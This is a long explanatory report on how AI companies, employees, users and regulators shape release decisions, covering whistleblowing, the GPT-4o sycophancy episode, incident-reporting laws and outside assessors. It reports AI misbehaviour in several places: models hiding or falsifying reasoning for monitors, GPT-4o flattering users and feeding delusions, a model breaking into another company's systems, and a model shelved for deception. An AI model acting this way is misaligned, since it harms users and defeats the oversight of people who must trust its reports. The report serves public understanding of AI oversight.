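The two months include both detection and reporting, and the remedy depends on which took longer. If Anthropic took most of that time to find the tip, it needed better monitoring. If staff found it early and spent weeks deciding whom to tell, it needed a named person with a deadline for contacting the police. A company can address both delays by setting one target that runs from the incident and another from its discovery.

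Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension prevents similar incidents more reliably than a faster warning would, but it stops the company from testing how its models behave on the open internet.

### Protection for people who speak up

An employee is less likely to use any of these routes if she could lose her job or savings by doing so. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company dropped the clause and released most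 former employees from the ban on criticism.

The clause could silence people even if OpenAI never enforced it, because few people would risk most of their savings to test it. The next month, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They asked companies to stop using such agreements to suppress warnings about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked for protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed.

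The law gave worried employees limited help. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal acts, while New York's also covers reports of serious and specific risks to public health or safety. Releasing a dangerous AI model may not be illegal, so a Californian employee who warned the authorities about such a model could have been unprotected.

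California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. They do not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

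OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for safety concerns. The monthly update gives safety staff one, but only for concerns within the law's scope. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A reviewer's concern about one violent user would normally fall short of that. A product engineer who happens to discover a catastrophic risk might also lack protection under the law, because assessing such risks is not her job. OpenAI's policy is broader because it bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith or reports one to a public authority, but OpenAI itself first decides whether it has complied.

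Taking a concern to a private safety group or a journalist is much riskier. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, who knew of no law that protects such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A company has a fair interest in controlling who sees the design of its systems, since a leak could help a rival or an attacker.

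OpenAI said that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, but the three dispute its account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that working with outsiders was part of their jobs. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, for which OpenAI was still developing its rules. Balesni wrote that he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had asked the IT staff to remove her access to an executive's account before she accidentally opened a sensitive email through it, which she reported within minutes.

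Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the three shared. Their letter does not describe a warning that OpenAI punished, so the case may not be about whistleblowing. The case may still discourage warnings, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke will avoid anything that looks like what they did. OpenAI could reduce that fear without changing its decision by publishing what staff may share, with whom, and whose approval they need.

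In the European Union, the law may protect an employee who goes public if she first reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also protect her if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent or that reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation. OpenAI lists these conditions in an appendix to its policy. The first condition gives the company a reason to answer promptly, because an employee who gets no answer in time may be free to go to the press.

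### The staff debate in November 2026

By late 2026 some employees had a concern too broad to report as a single incident. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the monitors. Some staff thought researchers could fix these problems. Others wanted to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

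OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", a response to the staff who would keep the models in-house and consistent with METR's argument that the danger starts before release. Anthropic also said that it might slow down even at a cost, and that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security. Neither company told Mills how an employee could challenge a decision to keep training.

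Mills's sources were anonymous, and her report does not show how many coworkers shared their view. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. However, someone can want more time for safety work without thinking that a finished model is too dangerous to release.

The routes described above suit a failed test or a missed alert, where an employee can point to a date, a model and some evidence. They are less suited to a researcher who thinks her company should stop training altogether, because she is disputing its strategy. Under OpenAI's policy, she could use the channel correctly and Compliance could still close the review, with nothing changed, after finding that the right executives had considered the question.

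A worried employee's last resort is to resign. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, later wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense, according to AsiaOne. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed four recent departures in August, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, formerly head of mission alignment. Axios did not report why the four left, so their departures may not all have been protests. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work that month.

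If he is right, the fear of losing staff can slow a company down, but it works best before anyone has left. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees reversed a decision of the company's board by threatening to leave together. A single researcher who resigns has much less influence, and she gives up her access to the models, the test results and the colleagues she might have persuaded. The company may replace her with someone less worried. Resigning makes more sense for a researcher whose internal warnings have already failed, if she can afford it and is free to explain why she left.

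## How users' concerns enter release decisions

Most users influence a release without knowing it, through the answers they rate, the version they happen to try and the subscriptions they cancel. The developer turns this behaviour into statistics, which its staff interpret. An employee who thinks a model is unsafe, by contrast, can warn a specific person directly.

### What each channel picks up

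Developers rely heavily on A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions of a product and compare how the two groups behave. Users can raise concerns through other channels, such as lawsuits, only after someone has been hurt.

| Channel | What it detects | What it misses | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as a thumbs-up | Answers that people like or dislike at once | Harm that feels pleasant or appears later | Not directly, though the developer may train the model on them |
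| A/B tests | Average differences in preference and use | Rare or slow harm, and harm to people who are not users | Only if the company agrees to hold back a version that does badly |
| Complaints | Faults that annoy people enough to write | Faults that users enjoy or don't notice | Rarely, since most arrive after release, but they can force a reversal |
| User research | Reasons for behaviour, and effects over weeks | Later effects, and people who won't take part | Only if the company turns a finding into a required test |
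| Expert testers | Odd behaviour that no test measures | Problems that take weeks of ordinary use to appear | Only if the company gives their judgement that weight |
| Public consultation | What people think the rules should be | How a particular model behaves | No, but it can change the rules for later models |
| Lawsuits | Severe harm to particular people | Harm that is too small or too hard to prove | Only if a court orders it, usually long after release |

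In their review of 161 studies, Deng and colleagues found little sign that companies involved users in responsible AI work before 2022, although practitioners thought they should. Since 2023 more teams have asked users to help test and audit AI systems, and some include incidents reported to customer service in their audits. But users still tend to come in after the team has settled the main features, and their views usually reach the developers through a user researcher.

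Some of this delay is hard to avoid, because people can't try a feature that doesn't exist yet. Company leaders also hesitate to show unfinished features to outsiders, and company limits on collecting demographic data make it hard to recruit people from marginalised groups. Teams therefore fall back on customer support and ordinary product research, which companies rarely design to detect unfairness or harm. Customers have more influence when they ask for something a company can sell. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining models' decisions won support once managers saw that customers wanted it.

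### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, and OpenAI updated its personality several times. The April 2025 update made it sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

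OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and trains the model to produce answers with higher total scores. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

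A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can change which answer training favours. Suppose, with invented scores, that an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.9 − 0.4w in total and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.2w. Training favours the honest answer when w is below one third, so raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 makes it favour the flattering one.

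The results of OpenAI's pre-launch checks mostly looked good. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm done by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them.

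OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers, and it launched the update because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

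OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and nobody could measure the problem precisely. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Under the new rule, a tester's unease could stop a release, but OpenAI did not say who would weigh it against the test results. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for going beyond users' requests and for deception, one of the grounds it had listed.

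### Where the New York Times account differs

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It agrees with the company's account of the main events but makes the warning sound much clearer than the company does.

| Question | OpenAI's account | New York Times account |
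|---|---|---|
| Did testers identify sycophancy? | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss it |
| What favoured the launch? | Good test results and positive signals from users | Users preferred the new version and were more likely to return daily |
| Was there a test for sycophancy? | Related research had not yet become part of launch checks | Work on one was under way, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022 |
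| What replaced the update? | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | A version from late March that was also sycophantic |

If the Times is right about the Slack channel, OpenAI overrode a specific warning about a known risk, though by its own account it discounted a vague impression. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy in Slack but never entered it in the formal test results. OpenAI published its account within a week, but it had a reputation to repair. Some of the newspaper's sources spoke anonymously, and they were recalling events after people had died and families had sued. Still, three employees described the channel and four described the daily return rates, so neither detail depends on one person's memory.

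The newspaper's account of the replacement version is better supported. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which would include the one from March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose the improvements in maths, science and coding. The company had removed the worst of the flattery, but users still had a model that Altman considered too flattering.

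OpenAI had also received a warning from users in March, a month before the update. Altman and other leaders got emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. The senders were delighted with the product, so a system that searched for complaints would have missed them. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

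### Liking an answer and being glad of it later

A thumbs-up records what a user thought of an answer at the time, but the user may think differently after acting on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations by whether Claude might have led the user towards false beliefs, judgements that were not really the user's own, or actions that conflicted with the user's values. The most common severe risk, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

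The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that harm had happened, the ratings depended on whether the user had noticed. People who had sent a message written by Claude often regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me", and rated these conversations well below average. People who had come to believe something false gave higher ratings than average, and most showed no regret.

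Asking users again after a month would therefore catch many regretted messages but few false beliefs. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and the researchers could not see how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the finding is awkward for the company.

Training on preferences does not necessarily make the problem worse. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues had a model write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful deference. They then used a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, to select the highest-scoring answers. This preference model had also learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and selecting with it barely changed the rate of problem answers. Raw ratings can reward bad advice, but a developer can partly offset this with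 other signals, as OpenAI's main reward signal had done before April 2025.

Frequent use is an even weaker sign of benefit than a rating. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI therefore could not treat a rise in daily use as evidence that its users were better off. The result does not show that ChatGPT harmed the heaviest users, because unhappy people may use it more.

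A company that discounts users' choices has to decide what they would want on reflection, and it may be wrong. OpenAI's staff argued about this in 2020, when Replika, an app for creating AI companions, was using the company's technology. Some thought the arrangement too risky for emotionally vulnerable people, while others said adults should be free to do as they liked. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could periodically check in with users. This would give a company better evidence of what people endorse, although a user who reports being happy may still be mistaken about what the assistant has told them.

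### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress in a given week. At the time, about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
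| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures can't be added together, because some people show more than one sign. They also include false alarms. If 700 people in a million had symptoms and the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would add about 1,000 false cases to the 700 real ones. Clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT made worse, since many would have been ill anyway. However, mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

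Even a serious effect on such a small group would be hard to see in an A/B test. Suppose 10,000 people try each version for a week. At OpenAI's rate, about seven people using the old version would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the new version doubled the rate, about 14 of its users would. The standard deviation of the difference is about √(7 + 14), or 4.6, so a gap of seven could easily arise by chance. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected numbers would be 70 and 140, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The larger trial would detect the increase only if someone counted these signs, and it would expose ten times as many people to the possible harm.

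OpenAI tests separately for how its models respond to users in distress. It already tested them on conversations about suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests for future releases. Clinicians judged that its updated GPT-5 model gave 39–52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. A separate test protects a small group of users better than an average across all users does, because other users' satisfaction can't offset failures that affect the group.

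OpenAI checks whether users mind its safety measures. When it added summaries that help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time, it found no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. It therefore avoided the harder decision of what to do if users had preferred answers without the summaries.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced that conflict when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 was less flattering and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media later found it better at detecting mental health problems. But many users found it cold, and Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from their accounts with no transition period.

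Within days Altman agreed to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that the backlash had forced the reversal.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest on X. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it, for instance in creative work. One person who used the model as a creative business partner called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Lai also found that losing the choice of model helped turn personal grievances into a protest about users' rights, though the data show only an association. A few months' notice might have met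 much of that objection without committing OpenAI to keep the model forever.

OpenAI limited the access it had restored. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). People had their preferred model back for most purposes, but OpenAI kept it out of some of the conversations that worried the company most. Users who valued GPT-4o as a confidant most wanted it in those same conversations.

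On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and tone. The protesters' *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users had begun building their own versions of the model.

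This time OpenAI went ahead. Developers could still use an older, fixed version of GPT-4o through the company's programming interface, but Wu found that the version matching the later ChatGPT model disappeared from the interface on 17 February. The protest had kept the model available to users for about six more months and influenced later models.

### Which users OpenAI heard

The 0.1% figure makes the remaining demand look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people. OpenAI had also restored GPT-4o only for paying customers and no longer made it the default. If 5% of all users could select the model, 0.1% of the total would be 2% of those with a choice. Usage figures partly reflect the company's decisions about who can find a product and what it costs.

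Loud protest is also a poor measure of how many people care. The posts that Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, which posted nearly four times each on average. Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 original posts in several languages up to March 2026, but found them by searching for the campaign's hashtag, which people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use. Neither study can show whether most users wanted GPT-4o back.

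OpenAI wrote that it had restored the model after hearing from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", its individual subscribers. Business and education customers have a more formal route. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how they can switch on some older models for a limited period while they adapt. Free users got neither arrangement.

The people GPT-4o harmed were much less visible in the protest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. People who believe a chatbot's false claims are unlikely to campaign against it. The families of those harmed acted mainly through the courts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had taken his own life, sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards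 could weaken in long conversations. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a court had brought several mental health cases together in one California proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more.

The protesters and the bereaved families wanted different things from the same product, and what the protesters wanted was closer to OpenAI's commercial interest. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. Consumer protection regulators can add pressure for safety, but OpenAI could see the loss of users almost immediately.

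### What practitioners and the public value

Staff who interpret users' feedback may also have different priorities from the users. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US population, 755 online task workers and 175 AI practitioners. They excluded inattentive respondents, leaving 516, 607 and 140 people. Participants picked the five most important of 12 values, then rated values and chose between conflicting ones in settings such as medicine, bank loans and film recommendations.

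Among the public, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. They also rated most values as less important. The groups agreed more when they had to choose between two values. All three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and most people put privacy ahead of performance. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned towards fairness.

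The make-up of the workforce explains some of the difference. Women and Black respondents rated most values as more important, and their smaller numbers among practitioners explained about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely to call themselves liberal, which explained about 27% of the difference in fairness ratings. Hiring a more representative staff would therefore close only part of the gap.

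Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, and the rest came from mailing lists at one large technology company, so they were not a representative sample. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* also appeared before ChatGPT, so its participants were not thinking about chatbots that act as confidants. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) points out that the survey gives little insight into why people ranked the values as they did. Other surveys of practitioners have produced different rankings. Deng and colleagues cite two, from 2024 and 2025, in which practitioners put reliability and safety above fairness.

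Jakesch and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between safety and an earlier release. People who rank safety first may still be unwilling to wait six months for a useful tool, as the demand for GPT-4o suggests. To learn how much delay the public would accept, a company would have to tell people both the risk and the waiting time.

### Consultations that changed a product

OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide for their views on its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It found that many already agreed with the rules. Where they disagreed, staff adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Participants' objections could therefore change the rules for later models, but only where OpenAI accepted them.

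Experts can speak for users who are unlikely to answer a survey. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of advisers on mental health, child development and technology. Before the council formally existed, some of its members had helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents whose child might be in distress. The council would only advise OpenAI, which wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

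A bigger test was "adult mode", a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman announced it hours after OpenAI introduced the council, and without warning his staff, according to The Decoder. The council unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch but said adult mode was still coming. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

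The council got the outcome it wanted, but employees and investors also objected, and the age-checking system wrongly classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. At that rate, about 12 million of the 100 million users under 18 each week could have gained access. The decision also denied the feature to adults who wanted it, whom the council of experts was never meant to represent. If the age checks had worked and investors had backed the plan, OpenAI could have launched adult mode over the council's unanimous objection.

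## How regulators and outside assessors take part

OpenAI's expert council could only advise the company about adult mode. Some outsiders have more power because a law or contract entitles them to information, and a few can fine a developer or take its model off the market. Outsiders set rules in advance, test models before release, receive incident reports and enforce the rules afterwards, but hardly any can block a release.

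| Role | Who does it | What the developer hands over | When | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | State legislatures, the European Union | A safety framework and a report on each new model | By the time of release | Only if a rule forbids the release, which the state laws below do not |
| Testing | Federal testers, outside assessors | Access to models, records and sometimes staff | As agreed with the developer | None |
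| Receiving incident reports | Offices in California, the European Union and, from 2027, New York | An account of what happened | Within hours or days of discovery | None from the report alone |
| Enforcing | Attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, the European Commission, courts | Documents and testimony | On demand | The European Commission and courts can restrict a product, usually after release |

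### What the laws require

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a report on a new model no later than the model's release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They send California officials summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state does not approve the framework or the model.

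The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Those that do sign give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

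METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, illustrates the work involved. Under this template, a developer starts assessing risk when pre-training begins. It runs lighter tests each time effective computing power doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before giving more teams access to the model or giving the model new tools. It carries out the full assessment before release and then, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models.

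New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Late amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban.

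| Law | Incident | Deadline for the first report | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
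| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | As above |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | As above | As above |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above | As above |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |

These periods start at different points after an incident. California's starts when the company discovers the incident, the EU code's when the company learns that its model was involved, and New York's when the company concludes that an incident has occurred. Suppose a model breaks into another company's systems and the model's developer finds out a week later, as OpenAI did in July 2026. If the breach were reportable in all three places, the developer would have to report it within 12 days of the breach under the EU code and within 22 days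 in California. New York's deadline would be 10 days after the breach if the developer recognised at once that the incident counted, but later if its lawyers took another week to decide.

Many incidents don't have to be reported. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police almost certainly falls outside the definition. The July break-in might too, since nobody was hurt, although it could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code.

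Short deadlines also force companies to report before they understand what happened. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes investigating an incident, fixing its causes and using what staff learned to write the report. A company cannot finish all of that in two days. The EU code therefore allows a brief first report, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

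The laws can also miss dangerous models that were trained with little computing power. OpenAI notes that its older Preparedness Framework, unlike the newer framework it wrote for regulators, does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. The newer framework covers internal models only in some cases, and only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A model that only employees use, but that could help someone build a weapon, might therefore come under the Preparedness Framework and not the newer one.

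EU fines can give companies a much stronger reason to comply than California's. A single California fine of $1 million, even if certain, would not outweigh the $40 million cost of the two-week delay in the earlier example. If the company had revenue of $20 billion, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, so a 7% chance of paying it would outweigh the cost of the delay. Companies also have reasons to comply besides fines, because a violation can help victims in court and alarm customers.

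SB 53 also lets California's attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A strict framework therefore exposes a company to more penalties than a vague one, which gives the company a reason to promise less. The law limits this by making companies publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

Only the European Commission has an explicit power to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. CIO Dive reported in May 2026 that Illinois lawmakers had sent their governor a bill that would add outside audits. The audits would give the state better evidence, but not the Commission's power over models.

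### Federal testing and the White House accord

Federal agencies in the United States test models before release only if the developer agrees. In May 2026 President Trump dropped an order for voluntary reviews on the day he was due to sign it. He said he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, according to CIO Dive. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought Anthropic's preview of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, had probably prompted the idea of federal vetting. An order in June set up voluntary testing.

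The order left much about the reviews undecided. In early August the administration briefed some companies on a framework for them, but Axios reported that the companies still did not know how long a review would take, who would see their models or what the government hoped to learn. The framework also relied on undefined concepts, such as a sufficient national risk. That same week OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay GPT-6 Astra. An official described the delay as voluntary, so the government did not make the decision.

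Government testers can still find problems a company has missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined the flaws with other techniques to take control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the product was already on sale when the testers found them. A voluntary arrangement would be much harder to sustain if a finding required three months of retraining instead of a quick, cheap repair.

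On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with Trump. It commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally binding, though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

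The White House added deadlines on 3 December. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a standard to audit against. Each company would also choose, and presumably pay, its own auditor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to established standards and answer to a regulator.

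### Investigations and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

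A subpoena demands evidence, so it does not show that either company broke the law. Under a subpoena, unlike in voluntary testing, a company can't simply decline to hand over an awkward document. However, the FTC's power over deception depends largely on what a company has told its customers, so a developer that promised a particular test and skipped it would be easier to pursue than one that had promised nothing.

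Nonprofits have asked a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, which no American regulator has the power to do. Public Citizen and other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

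State attorneys general have more direct power over OpenAI through the conditions they set in 2025 for its reorganisation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that those conditions cover decisions such as how soon to resume training and testing after the July incident. It wants the nonprofit that controls OpenAI to account for how it handled those decisions, and sees early signs that the nonprofit's oversight has been too weak. The attorneys general could press the nonprofit to use its safety committee's power to halt a release. That would give a public authority something closer to a veto than SB 53 does, but only over one company.

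### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside assessors usually work by agreement with the developer and have no power to punish it. In September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. In November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. The table combines the assessors' own announcements with OpenAI's description, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

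| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its tests and monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
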